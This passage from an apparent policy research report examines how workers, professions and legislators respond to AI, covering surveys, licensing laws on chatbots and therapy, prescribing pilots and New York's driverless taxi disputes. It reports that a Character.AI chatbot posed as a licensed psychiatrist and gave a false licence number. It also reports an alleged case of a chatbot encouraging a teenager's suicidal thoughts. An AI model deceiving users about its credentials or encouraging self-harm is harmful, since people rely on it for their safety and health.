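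The low figure for compensation has several possible explanations. Few workers had visibly lost jobs to AI by April 2026, so there was no large group to compensate. This fits the prediction that people seek restriction first and compensation once a loss looks certain, but a single early period can't show whether the second stage will follow. Many countries also already have unemployment insurance, and politicians who are satisfied with it have no need to mention it in a speech about AI.

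### How parties differ

Parties discussed AI and work about equally often but said very different things about it. The percentages below are Chueri and Törnberg's estimates, adjusted for differences between countries and years. They add up to more than 100% because a speech can describe AI as both a threat and an opportunity.

| Party family | View of AI's effect on work | Main response |
|---|---|---|
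| Radical left | Threat in about 90% of speeches, opportunity in fewer than a third | Restriction |
| Greens | Threat more often than opportunity | Restriction and enablement about equally |
| Social democrats | Threat and opportunity about equally | Enablement |
| Christian democrats, liberals, conservatives | Opportunity in 80–86%, threat in about a third | Enablement |
| Radical right | Opportunity in 80–86%, threat slightly more often than the mainstream right | Enablement |

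All the party families mentioned training at similar rates, probably because it appeals both to those who want faster adoption and to those who want to protect workers. Governing parties were somewhat more positive about AI and more supportive of enablement than opposition parties, even after controlling for ideology. Social democrats seem to contain two groups, since their speeches about threats usually called for restriction while their speeches about opportunities overwhelmingly called for investment.

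The radical right's position is surprising given that exposure to robots increased its support. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that AI fits its existing themes of national strength and the danger of falling behind other countries, while rights for workers and unions fit less well. The voting studies also make the position less surprising, because if workers who lost out to robots were attracted by nationalism or a general promise of protection, a radical-right party could keep their votes without opposing technology.

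The two groups of voters may also be different people. Many of the machinists in the robot studies have little to fear from a system that drafts contracts, and may welcome one. Chueri and Törnberg measured parties' statements rather than their voters' preferences, and their data come from a later period than those in the robot studies. Radical-right parties could still turn against AI if their supporters start losing work to it.

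For now, workers who respond to automation by voting for the radical right are backing parties that mostly want more AI. This is some evidence for the prediction that when people who lose from automation are unorganised, their resistance shows up more in voting than in policy.

### From speeches to policy

Speeches are a poor measure of what governments do. Chueri and Törnberg point out that coalitions, courts, civil servants, unions and employers help shape policy. Their method also gives a minister announcing a new law the same weight as a backbencher making a complaint. Since governing parties favour enablement more than opposition parties do, policy may be even more favourable to AI than the speeches are.

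But policy could also be more restrictive, because asset holders often get their way without much public debate. California's law on electric utilities passed unanimously, so counting speeches for and against it would have shown little about who influenced it. Professional bodies may also take their case to a court or licensing board. Those that the law already protects only need legislators to leave the law unchanged, which may require no speeches.

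## Surveys and experiments: do threatened workers want AI restricted?

Surveys can ask people directly whether they want AI restricted, whereas a vote covers many issues at once. Researchers can also warn randomly chosen participants about their jobs, or let them use AI, and compare their answers with the other participants' answers. If people want restrictions because they fear losing an asset, they should want them more after learning that their own work is at risk.

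### Warnings and first-hand experience

Heinrich and Witko (2025), in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, tested whether news about how technology would affect jobs increases support for regulation. Some respondents learned about its effects on routine, repetitive work, others learned about its effects on white-collar work, and a comparison group received a placebo. Heinrich and Witko expected the news to increase support, especially among people whose own type of work it described. The average response was modest, but the news about AI strongly increased support among people who knew a lot about technology.

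A warning may matter only to people who understand AI well enough to see how it could affect their jobs. If so, opposition could grow as more people learn about the technology. But Heinrich and Witko randomly assigned only the news, not how much people knew about technology. People who know technology well probably have more education and higher pay on average, so they may have responded strongly because they had more to lose.

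Reading about AI also differs from watching it do your work. In July 2023, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia recruited 1,041 working-age British adults with ChatGPT accounts for *Rage against the machine?* (2025). Participants improved an email about a workplace dispute, judged how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answered questions about a difficult text. The researchers encouraged 504 participants to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to.

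Using ChatGPT didn't make people more likely to expect to lose their jobs, either to AI or to someone with better technological skills. According to the 2024 draft of *Rage Against the Machine?*, it made them 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some uses of it. It also increased support for government-provided training. Haslberger and his colleagues suggest that users expected to do well themselves but worried about people who wouldn't, though they did not test this explanation directly.

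The experiment is weak evidence about people who feel threatened, because it included few of them. Only about a tenth of participants feared losing their job to someone more skilled with technology. The effect of using ChatGPT on this fear also differed by education. It raised the share from 6% to 14% among people without a degree, while the share among graduates fell from 11% to 8%, which could be due to chance. In addition, ChatGPT could do much less of anyone's job in 2023 than AI can now. The safest conclusion is that using a helpful tool doesn't by itself make people want to restrict it.

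Haslberger and colleagues also describe two earlier sets of experiments on automation. In Spain, Gallego and co-authors (2022) found that information about the risks of new technology increased support for slowing the technology down, but not for compensating those who lost out. Zhang (2022) found that information about automation changed people's beliefs about the risk without changing the policies they wanted. The Spanish result resembles the earlier prediction that asset holders seek restriction before compensation, but that prediction was about holders with a legal veto, which most Spanish workers don't have.

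### Occupation and perceived risk

If assets shape opinion, people in different occupations should want different amounts of regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. On a scale from 1 to 7, average agreement that AI requires regulation was 5.28. Occupation made no significant difference once they controlled for other characteristics. People who saw AI as a high risk scored about 0.63 points higher than those who saw it as a low risk, similar to the gap between people aged 65 or over and those under 35.

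This evidence against the asset explanation is weaker than it seems. Lundgren and Tallberg used only four occupational groups: professionals and managers, skilled non-manual workers, manual workers, and people outside the labour force. A translator and a surgeon would both count as professionals, although AI threatens them very differently. The risk question also concerned "human society", so a high score could reflect fear of autonomous weapons. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that worries about job losses may be widely shared rather than concentrated in certain occupations. They hadn't planned this analysis in advance and label it exploratory.

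In the main experiment, respondents chose between pairs of made-up proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing and warfare. Proposals meant to protect people's safety won 12 percentage points more often than proposals meant to promote innovation. For workplace AI, people who expected it to affect them badly preferred safety more strongly. This result is closer to evidence of self-interest, but these people may have expected more surveillance or duller work rather than lower pay.

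The 1,632 "elite" respondents, who had high education, high income and a professional or managerial job, had a preference for safety 8.5 points weaker than that of people with none of these. The elite group presumably has many of the most valuable skills and licences, so having a lot to lose evidently doesn't make people especially favour safety rules. Some of them may expect to gain from AI. Others may want protection that general safety rules wouldn't give them. For example, a lawyer could oppose strict rules for AI companies and still want the law to reserve legal advice for lawyers.

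### What a guaranteed income doesn't replace

So far, this report has measured workers' losses by their earnings, but people also get other things from work. For *What is Work For?* (2026), Jacobs surveyed 8,234 adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026, with support from Google DeepMind, where Jacobs works. Jacobs asked the 7,106 who had jobs whether they would quit in return for a guaranteed income of 60% of their salary, keeping benefits such as healthcare and pensions. The offer then rose in steps of 10 percentage points to 120%.

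About three-quarters would quit for their full salary, but a fifth would refuse even 120% of it. The table applies these answers to a hypothetical group of 100 workers who each earn $60,000. It assumes that a government has to make everyone the same offer because it can't tell who would settle for less.

| Offer, as a share of salary | Yearly payment per worker | Workers who accept | Total yearly cost |
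|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $48,000 | Just over 50 | About $2.4 million |
| 90% | $54,000 | About 65 | $3.5 million |
| 100% | $60,000 | About 75 | $4.5 million |
| 120% | $72,000 | About 80 | $5.8 million |

Raising the offer from 100% to 120% persuades only five more people. It costs about $1.26 million a year, or $252,000 for each of the five, because the other 75 get the increase too.

Jacobs models the income a worker needs as

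T* = M + (N_W − N_NW) / α,

where M is the worker's pay, N_W is the value of everything else the job provides, N_NW is the value of what the worker would have outside it, and α converts these values into money. Suppose a nurse earning $60,000 values the purpose and company of the job at $15,000 a year more than the free time that quitting would bring. The nurse needs $75,000, or 125% of salary, and refuses every offer in the survey. A colleague who values the free time at $15,000 more than the purpose and company would settle for $45,000.

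Jacobs classified workers by what they valued most about their jobs. A third cared most about the work itself, such as its purpose or the chance to learn, and 23% of this group refused every offer. Among the 26% who cared most about pay and benefits, 14% refused. The two groups differed only slightly in the average income they wanted, by about 2% to 6% of salary depending on how Jacobs treated the people who refused.

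Some people may have refused because they expected promotions that a payment based on current salary would not match. But the youngest workers, who have the most raises ahead of them, asked for the least. Others may have doubted that any government would keep paying. Many who accepted may have planned to keep working and seen the payment as an addition to a new wage, so they might want more if AI left them with no other work. In a separate question, 55% of workers who cared most about status said they would seek another job or start a business if they lost their job and received a basic income. All the figures are uncertain because no respondent had to quit.

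For most workers, then, replacing lost pay might be enough compensation. A substantial minority would still feel worse off and have a reason to want AI restricted, even if they trusted the government to pay. To satisfy them, a restriction would need to preserve the work itself, since a tax on AI that funded payments would offer the same kind of compensation they had already turned down.

Workers who thought AI was more likely to replace them asked for less compensation, by 2 to 4 percentage points of salary for each standard deviation of perceived threat. This fits the prediction that people become more interested in compensation as a loss looks more certain, because they no longer compare the offer with a secure salary. But Jacobs warns that pessimistic people might both expect to lose their jobs and settle for less.

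In the survey, people who thought AI would replace them were no more likely to say they would vote for a right-wing or populist party. People who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry took a more negative view of AI's effect on politics, and the link was stronger among those who valued their work for more than pay. These findings are also correlations, because Jacobs did not randomly assign either the threat or the reasons for working. Someone who already distrusts politicians may be quicker to see AI as a threat, and having a good job may lead a person to value work for its own sake. None of the political questions was about whether people wanted AI restricted.

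### Resistance inside firms

Employees can resist AI without new laws by withholding what they know. In early 2025, Cullen, Li and Li (*Labor as Capital*, 2025) showed each of 1,039 full-time American workers one of two short videos. Both videos showed AI doing office tasks, but only one explained that AI can learn these tasks from recordings of employees at work.

Workers who saw that explanation scored 35% higher on an index of unwillingness to share their knowledge, for example by documenting their work or recording a demonstration. They were also somewhat more likely to say they would work more slowly or avoid monitored systems, but that difference could be due to chance. When asked for permission to use their survey answers to train an AI survey-taker, they were only about 3% less willing than the others, and that result was borderline. People seem readier to say they would withhold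 knowledge than to do it, although survey answers are worth much less than a career's expertise.

Cullen and colleagues argue that withholding expertise is a rational way to protect future pay. In a simplified version of their model, a worker produces $100,000 a year and splits it equally with the employer, so the worker earns $50,000. The employer then trains an AI system on the worker's recorded expertise, and the system can produce $40,000 a year alone. The worker now adds only $60,000 to what the system can produce, and earns half of that, or $30,000. The worker keeps the same job and skills but earns $20,000 a year less because they shared their expertise.

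Among workers who saw the explanation, 70% wanted the right to sell their own work data. In the model, this right can backfire when two workers know the same things, because the employer needs only one worker's data and neither can hold out for a good price. They do better by bargaining together, because the employer then gets no data without a deal. Similarly, an employee who withholds knowledge achieves little if a colleague with the same expertise cooperates.

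This experiment comes closer than the others to testing whether people protect an asset. Both groups learned that AI could do office work, so general alarm about AI can't easily explain the difference between them. But dislike of surveillance could explain it, because the video that mentioned recordings also reminded workers that employers monitor them.

Managers can slow AI adoption too. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) showed about 2,000 American and British managers one of three videos, covering AI's potential to displace workers, its benefits for productivity, or basic facts about AI companies. The displacement video reduced managers' intentions to adopt AI or argue for it by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, so that about two-thirds of those who saw it scored below the average of those who saw the basic facts. The productivity video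 had no clear effect on average, perhaps because most managers already viewed AI favorably.

The same video also lowered managers' hiring intentions by 0.2 standard deviations, so a wish to protect their staff may not explain their response. Merritt and colleagues found that the video made managers see fewer benefits and more risks in AI, so they may have become more cautious. Managers also have their own positions to protect, which could depend on having a team to run, but the experiment didn't separate this motive from the others.

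These are stated intentions, and a manager who has just watched a video about job losses may not want to sound enthusiastic about AI. Better evidence of actual behaviour comes from an older technology. Merritt and colleagues cite a study of football factories in Pakistan, where workers misled owners about a new technique that would have cut costs, and few factories adopted it.

### Measuring what people would lose

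None of these studies estimates how much money each respondent would lose to AI. Few record how long people have worked in their occupation, what they owe, which credentials they hold or what it would cost them to move.

| Study | Closest measure of a personal loss | Why it isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Heinrich and Witko | Whether the news was about the respondent's type of work | People in the same type of work can have very different alternatives |
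| Haslberger and colleagues | Expected chance of losing a job | Losing a job may cost a little or a lot |
| Lundgren and Tallberg | Expected personal effect of workplace AI | A bad effect need not involve money |
| Jacobs | Income needed to quit, and confidence about finding an equally good job | Choosing to quit is different from losing work to AI |
| Cullen and colleagues | Pay, and knowledge the employer hasn't recorded | Some of this knowledge may be just as useful to another employer |
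| Merritt and colleagues | Managers' views of AI's risks and benefits | These views concern more than the manager's own income |

Even a direct question about replacement can mislead researchers about which workers expect AI to harm them. In Jacobs's survey, roughly half of the workers who expected AI to replace their job and who valued work mainly for reasons other than pay thought AI would be good for the availability of work in their industry. Many of them may have expected to change jobs without losing much.

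A better study would start with people in exposed occupations, some licensed and some not. *Addressing the Distributional and Occupational Consequences of AI Adoption in the Workplace*, presented at a conference in April 2026, takes this first step with experiments on 6,000 people in such occupations in the United States, Germany and Italy. Researchers would then need to ask about respondents' pay, best alternative job, years until retirement, debt, licences and union membership, and check the answers against payroll or tax records where possible.

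These data would distinguish between people who have the same exposure score. The 45-year-old professional from the first section earns $120,000, could earn $70,000 elsewhere, and would lose about $623,000 over 20 years if AI eliminated the premium. A colleague with the same job, age and salary who could earn $110,000 elsewhere would lose about $125,000. If asset losses drive resistance, the same bad news about their occupation should increase the first person's support for restrictions more than the second's.

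An experiment could randomly assign workers to read real forecasts that differ on whether AI will take over the expert part of their job or only the routine part. Another group would learn about AI's errors in the same occupation, to show how people respond to a safety problem without a forecast about their pay. Participants would say separately whether they wanted AI restricted in their own occupation, restricted everywhere, or allowed with compensation. They could also donate part of their participation fee to a real campaign, so that supporting a position would cost them money.

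Researchers could ask people who support a restriction on AI whether they would still want it if they were guaranteed replacement of any income they lost. Those who change their minds were probably worried about money, but the rest may care about safety or the work itself, or may distrust the guarantee. Researchers would need to ask them why they still want the restriction.

Such a study would have to be large. With 1,000 participants, half of whom receive the bad news, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as 0.35 standard deviations between the responses of people with large and small potential losses. With 6,000, they would have the same chance of detecting a difference of about 0.14. The researchers should also contact the participants again two years later, when some will have lost income and can report what they did about it.

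## Disputes over AI in licensed professions

Researchers can ask survey respondents whether they want AI restricted to protect their income or to protect the public. Legislators and licensing boards nearly always say they are protecting the public, so checking that claim requires looking at the rules they write and who asked for them.

### How a rule about people bars software

Licensing laws usually allow only licensed people to do certain work, such as diagnosing an illness or representing a client in court, and to use titles such as doctor or lawyer. Legislators wrote these rules for people, who can qualify by finishing a degree and passing an exam. A chatbot can't get a licence however good its advice is, so a rule meant to keep out unqualified people can also keep out competent software.

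Many licensing laws forbid a "person" to practise without a licence, and a chatbot isn't a person. Officials can accuse the company that runs the chatbot of unlicensed practice, as Pennsylvania has done. Legislatures can also pass a new law to clarify how the rules apply to chatbots, as New York has tried to do.

Courts decide whether licensing rules violate free-speech rights. Law360's *3rd Circ. Says History Backs NJ Telehealth License Rule* reports that a federal appeals court recently let New Jersey require out-of-state doctors to get a local licence before advising its residents by video. The court held that the rule fits a centuries-old tradition of regulating medicine and doesn't need the strictest free-speech review. An AI company that defended its chatbot's medical advice as speech would have to explain why that advice deserves more protection than a doctor's.

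Private plaintiffs can sue too, usually after an injury. A Florida pastor has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*).

Licensing boards have the most obvious conflict of interest, because practising members of the profession often run them. In North Carolina, dentists complained to their board about people without dental licences who whitened teeth for less. The board, most of whose members were practising dentists, ordered these competitors to stop. In 2015 the US Supreme Court noted that few of the complaints mentioned harm to customers and most were about low prices. It ruled that a board run by people in the trade isn't exempt from competition law unless the state actively supervises it.

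### Why occupations became licensed

Carollo, Hicks and colleagues (2025), in *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States*, tested both explanations on more than 250 occupations between 1870 and 2020 and found support for each. States were more likely to license occupations in which mistakes have serious consequences for consumers, and tended to license them earlier. But over time, licensing spread to occupations where the case for protecting consumers is weaker.

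Carollo and colleagues used European immigration to test whether new competition leads to licensing. An occupation might attract immigrants because it was growing, and growth could also lead to licensing. They therefore predicted the number of new workers in each occupation and state based on where earlier migrants from each country had settled and what work people from that country did. For example, if Italians had mostly settled in New York and many were barbers, a new wave of Italian migration would threaten barbers in New York more than barbers in Ohio.

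Occupations that faced more competition from immigrant workers were more likely to become licensed. Once an occupation was regulated, its immigrant workforce grew less for a given level of predicted immigration, which suggests that the rules shielded existing workers.

Across nine large occupations, the probability that a state regulated the occupation rose by more than 20 percentage points within five years of the founding of a state professional association. Some practitioners may have founded an association because they already expected a law, so lobbying may not explain the whole increase. Founding a national association had no detectable direct effect.

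Many of the professions that AI now competes with already have both a licence and an association.

### New York's S7263

The first Assembly version of New York's bill was very broad. It would have stopped chatbots from giving "any medical or psychological advice" (New York State Senate, *Assembly Bill A6545A*, 2025). *New York Senate Bill S07263* (New York State Senate, 2025), which Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced a month later, dropped that phrase and instead barred any "substantive response, information, or advice" that would be unlicensed practice if a person gave it. It covered lawyers and professions regulated under 13 articles of the state's education law, including medicine, nursing and engineering.

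Anyone harmed could sue for damages, and telling users that they were talking to a machine was no defence. Liability fell on whoever ran the chatbot, and Yolin (2026) notes in *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice* that it didn't extend to developers that only license their technology to others.

The bill's text covered more than chatbots that presented themselves as licensed professionals, as Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* pointed out. A tenant who asked a chatbot how to fight an eviction might have received unlawful legal advice even if the chatbot had said it wasn't a lawyer. A legal analysis on Mondaq quotes a description of the bill as ensuring that professional advice "is provided only by human professionals", a much broader aim than stopping impersonation. The bill's title,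 however, referred only to chatbots "impersonating" professionals. Gonzalez said in a March 2026 statement, *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots*, that people could still get general information and advice from a chatbot that didn't present itself as a licensed professional.

The New York State Bar Association's Committee on AI and Emerging Technologies backed the bill in its *Memorandum in Support* (2026), but had significant concerns about covering so many professions at once. It wanted legislators to start where health, safety or constitutional rights were most at stake, and noted that other states had often started with mental health. The committee did not speak for the whole association. Its memorandum shows that some licence holders wanted a restriction, but pointing to therapy as a starting point suggests that they were not trying only to protect lawyers'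 fees.

The opponents also had money at stake. CTA, which represents more than 1,200 American technology companies, argued that existing law already protected consumers. In *S.7263 (Gonzalez) / A.65450-A (Zaccaro)* (2026), the Business Council of New York State asked legislators to target only chatbots that claim or imply that they are licensed. It also asked them to exempt AI that professionals use or directly supervise, because the original wording might have stopped a doctor from drafting clinical notes with AI.

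New York legislators then narrowed the bill in two steps. *Assembly Bill 6545-B* covered only impersonation and replaced private lawsuits with enforcement by the attorney general, who could seek up to $15,000 a day. *Senate Bill 7263-A*, dated 26 May 2026, made operators liable only if they had "knowingly" permitted the impersonation. It also excused operators whose users had deliberately bypassed their safeguards. *Assembly Bill 6545-C* has the same terms.

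The Business Council asked for the impersonation test in April, but Gonzalez, the bill's sponsor, had already described the bill in those terms in March, so the change may owe as much to the sponsor's own aim as to business lobbying. It removed most of the bill's value to anyone worried about competition. A chatbot that identifies itself as one could take a lawyer's clients without breaking the new rule, though older laws on unlicensed practice would still apply.

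The bill did not pass. LegiScan's *NY S07263* shows that it twice reached the last stage before a Senate vote, in May 2025 and March 2026, and went to the Rules Committee both times. The second referral was on 5 June 2026, the week legislators finished their session, according to MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026). In August Gonzalez introduced *Senate Bill 10675* (2026), which keeps the impersonation test and adds teachers.

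The legislature did pass other restrictions, according to City & State New York's *It was a pretty good year for regulating AI in New York* (2026). One would stop chatbots from giving minors unsupervised therapy. Another would protect newsroom staff from automation, although journalists are not licensed. In New York that year, a bill openly meant to protect jobs got further than a bill about licensed work.

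If an impersonation law passes, legislators may later broaden it. Carollo and colleagues found that states eventually replaced more than half of their milder occupational rules, such as those that protect only a title, with full licensing. States seldom repealed licensing.

### Pennsylvania's medical board

On 1 May 2026 Pennsylvania's medical board sued Character Technologies, whose Character.AI service lets users create chatbots with their own personalities. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), a state investigator searched the site for "psychiatry", chose a character called Emilie whose page described it as a doctor, and told it he felt sad, empty and tired. Emilie brought up depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could assess him for medication, it said this was within its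 remit as a doctor. It also claimed to be licensed in Pennsylvania and gave a false licence number.

By mid-April, users had interacted with the character Emilie about 45,500 times, though many of them may have treated it as fiction. The complaint's account of Emilie names no injured user, but under Pennsylvania law the board can ask a court to stop unlicensed practice without showing that it hurt anyone.

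The case is therefore strong evidence of deception but weak evidence of injury. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) reports that chatbots on five other sites also gave a reporter false Pennsylvania medical licence numbers when prompted. The reporter sometimes had to enter a description to create a doctor character, so the test doesn't show how often ordinary users came across false licence numbers.

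There is little sign that doctors pushed for the case. The state's Shapiro Administration says the case grew out of an AI task force that the Department of State set up after the governor's budget address in February. The administration asked the court to stop companion chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and giving medical advice. If a court ruled only against the false claim to be licensed, doctors would gain little protection from competition. If it ruled that the conversation itself was medical practice, companies whose chatbots don't claim to be licensed would also face legal risk. The law firm Cooley (2026) says the case also raises questions about oversight by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

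The case has no reported ruling, and Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that a coalition of state attorneys general then listed conditions they would want any buyer to meet, including the removal of characters that present themselves as therapists, doctors or attorneys. Pennsylvania could therefore get much of what it wanted through the sale, without a court deciding whether a chatbot can practise medicine.

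### Laws on AI therapy

Legislators have restricted AI most in therapy. By November 2026, seven states had banned AI therapy chatbots, according to *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026). The law firm Dechert contrasts earlier laws in Nevada, Illinois and Tennessee with New York's attempt to cover many professions at once.

An Illinois law of August 2025 prohibits anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes, but may not let it talk to clients therapeutically or make treatment decisions on its own. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation. The law exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help material, but not software that performs well in trials.

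Evidence of harm was easier to find here than in Pennsylvania's complaint. In the bankruptcy, the attorneys general cite a lawsuit in which a family alleges that a Character.AI chatbot encouraged a 14-year-old's suicidal thoughts before his death. That chatbot was a companion, so a law about services offered as therapy may not cover it. The same law could stop a company from offering a carefully tested treatment program.

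The Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers, whose members include many licensed therapists, also supported the bill. Its members see clients in crisis and would know about the dangers, but they sell the service that the law reserves for them. The chapter would have had reason to support the bill whether it wanted to protect clients or its members' income.

Utah took a different approach in its 2025 law on mental health chatbots, which gives companies a defence against a charge of unlicensed practice if they follow a written policy filed with the state. The policy must provide for licensed therapists to help develop the chatbot, and for tests to ensure that it poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed professional. Companies run these tests themselves, which is a weakness, but a chatbot can at least qualify based on its performance.

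### Prescriptions without a doctor's visit

Utah has also let AI do work that the law reserved for licensed prescribers. Its AI policy office can suspend state rules for a company during a trial. The first such pilot, with Doctronic, lets an AI system renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI worked alone.

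In a second pilot, which began on 5 October 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health can issue new prescriptions for acne. Becker's Hospital Review describes the safeguards in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they take effect, reviews decisions for the next 400 after they are made, and then checks a weekly sample.

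This staged review works as a test but isn't very sensitive. Suppose the AI makes a dangerous choice for 1% of patients and the reviewing physician always notices. The chance of at least one such case is 63% among the first 100 patients and over 99% among the first 500. If the rate is one in 1,000, the chance among 500 patients is only 39%. That may be good enough for acne cream, but a potentially lethal drug would need a much longer trial.

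The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a federal bill, would let an AI system count as a practitioner that can prescribe drugs if the FDA approved it and the state where it operates authorised it. A medical society that failed to persuade the FDA to reject a system could therefore still persuade its state legislature to refuse authorisation.

Neither pilot is evidence that AI prescribing is safe in general. The companies stand to gain as much from wider access as doctors may lose, so their assurances deserve as much scrutiny as doctors' objections. The acne pilot at least requires physicians to check the AI's decisions, and Utah can stop the trial if the physicians find too many mistakes.

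### Telling the motives apart

Concern for patients and concern for professionals' income both support banning AI as long as it is worse than a professional or nobody knows how good it is. Suppose either doctors or a chatbot could handle 10,000 consultations a year at $100 each. Doctors make a serious mistake in 2% of them and the chatbot in 4%. Banning the chatbot prevents 200 mistakes a year and keeps $1 million in fees for doctors. If a better chatbot makes mistakes in only 1%, the ban causes 100 extra mistakes a year and still protects the $1 million.

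In Carollo and colleagues' model, licensing can raise pay by keeping competitors out, but also by improving the average quality of a service, which increases demand for it. Professionals can therefore profit from a rule that really does protect the public. This is another reason why it is hard to infer their motives from the rule alone, as with the AI rules in science that Berggren modelled.

Concern for patients and concern for income should produce different rules once AI improves. Someone who cares only about patients should accept AI that meets a tested standard, while someone who cares only about income should want the law to require a professional no matter how well AI performs.

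| Rule | Can AI qualify by its performance? | Does the law require a professional? |
|---|---|---|
| New York's original bill | No | Yes, for any advice reserved to a profession |
| New York's amended bill | It doesn't need to | No, if the chatbot doesn't pose as one |
| Illinois's therapy law | No | Yes |
| Utah's therapy law | Yes, in the company's own tests | Only in developing the chatbot |
| Utah's acne pilot | Yes, under staged review | For every prescription at first, then for samples |
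| The federal prescribing bill | Yes, with FDA approval | No, but a state could refuse permission |

By this test, New York's original bill and Illinois's law look most like protection for licence holders. But legislators can have other reasons for leaving out a performance standard. A state may have no agency that can test a chatbot that changes every few weeks. Patients may need someone they can hold responsible, and a board can take away a therapist's licence but not a chatbot's. A legislature worried about testing could let the ban expire after a few years, and one worried about responsibility could require companies to carry insurance. Refusing both would make it more likely that the legislature meant to protect licence holders.

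A performance standard that nobody could meet can also hide a motive to protect professionals from competition. A rule that AI must never make a serious mistake would exclude a chatbot that makes one in 1% of cases, even if doctors make them in 2%. A fair standard would compare AI with the professionals people actually see, or with no help for people who can't afford a professional.

The narrowest rules aren't always best for consumers either. New York's amended bill would cover a chatbot that pretends to be a doctor but not one that gives dangerous advice without pretending to be a doctor, which could do just as much damage. Support for a broader rule therefore doesn't prove a wish to limit competition. As in North Carolina, the complaints that led to the rule are useful evidence of motive. A board has a better case if those complaints came mostly from injured patients than if they came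 mostly from its own members about prices.

### Professionals who gain from AI

Some licence holders can earn more when AI can do their work. Suppose a doctor earns $200 an hour by seeing four patients at $50 each. If the law lets AI prescribe but requires a doctor to approve every prescription, and each approval takes two minutes and pays $10, the doctor can earn $300 an hour. Patients pay a fifth of the old price. But the doctor now handles 30 patients an hour, as many as seven or eight doctors did before. Unless far more people seek treatment, most of the other doctors lose this work.

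Professionals who would supervise AI can therefore benefit more from a rule requiring supervision than from a ban. A supervision rule passes only half of the test above, because it allows AI but still requires a professional after the AI has been shown to work. Unlike a permanent requirement that a physician approve every prescription, Utah's acne pilot reduces the physician's role as evidence accumulates.

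Ownership also affects who gains from AI. New York has long restricted the corporate practice of the professions, which limits how far outside companies can sell professional services. If similar limits applied to AI, established professionals could own the practices that use it and keep part of the savings. A law firm partner could earn more by replacing junior lawyers' research with software, while a new graduate with the same licence but no share in the firm might not find a job. A professional body run mainly by established members may therefore welcome AI under supervision, even if many younger members lose their careers.

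## Disputes over AI among drivers, dockworkers and performers

Drivers are often more open about protecting their income than professional bodies, which usually defend their licences in the name of the public. Luis Sepulveda, a New York state senator, told Streetsblog that he isn't against driverless taxis but can't support something that would "leave that many people without a way of making an income". He and a colleague, Karines Reyes, proposed a law that would require a human driver in every taxi. Dockworkers and performers have won similar protections from their employers by striking.

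### Driverless taxis in New York

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, already runs driverless taxis in other American cities but needs several permissions in New York. State law requires a person ready to take control of any self-driving car being tested. The city transport department's guide for applicants, *Autonomous Vehicles in New York City*, also lists a state permit, a city permit and, for taxi services, a licence from the Taxi and Limousine Commission.

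In August 2025 Mayor Eric Adams's administration let Waymo test eight cars in parts of Manhattan and Brooklyn, with a specialist behind the wheel. That month a taxi drivers' federation asked Governor Kathy Hochul to stop the tests, according to WABC's *Taxi drivers call on Gov. Hochul to stop Waymo's driverless cars* (2025). In January 2026 Hochul instead proposed letting places outside New York City opt in to driverless taxi pilots, with a $1 million fee for each company.

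Hochul withdrew the proposal on 19 February. Reuters' *New York Governor Hochul pulls robotaxi pilot expansion proposal* (2026) quotes her spokesperson as saying that "the support was not there". Streetsblog's *Gov. Hochul Just Says ‘Way-No’ to Driverless Cabs* (2026) describes opposition from labour unions, street safety campaigners and the Independent Drivers Guild, a drivers' group that Uber supports. Reyes said that she and her colleagues hadn't yet met to discuss the plan, so no vote had tested the strength of the opposition when Hochul withdrew it.

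Waymo's city and state permits to test robot cars in New York both lapsed on 31 March. *New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026) blames the mayor, the taxi lobby and unions for keeping the company out. The Transport Workers Union thanked Mayor Zohran Mamdani for refusing to renew. But The City's *Waymo’s Robot Car Testing Ends in NYC After Permits Expire* (2026) reports only that the permits expired, and that Waymo hoped the state would renew its permit through the budget. A company needs both permits, so Mamdani couldn't have restarted the tests alone.

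Mamdani has said he will weigh taxi drivers' interests when he decides on rules for driverless cars, according to *New York City Is Keeping Waymo Off Its Streets For Now* (Sayers, 2026). This is not a promise to keep the cars out, but he has strong ties to the drivers. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance helped elect him, according to The Independent, and he campaigned on his part in its hunger strike for debt relief (City & State, 2025).

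For now, New York is keeping out only self-driving cars that have no human driver. Tesla has been testing its Cybercabs there with a person in the driver's seat. Khalifeh (2026), in *Are Tesla’s Cybercabs racing past NYC regulators?*, reports that the city requires no permit for this because it doesn't count a supervised system as autonomous.

### The safety report

Waymo told The City that its cars have 92% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the places where it operates. In July 2026 researchers at Hunter College, working with the campaign group Open Plans, objected that driverless taxis in New York would replace professional drivers, who are safer than average. According to Vital City, a policy magazine, their report put for-hire drivers' rate of serious crashes at one-fourteenth the rate for the average city vehicle.

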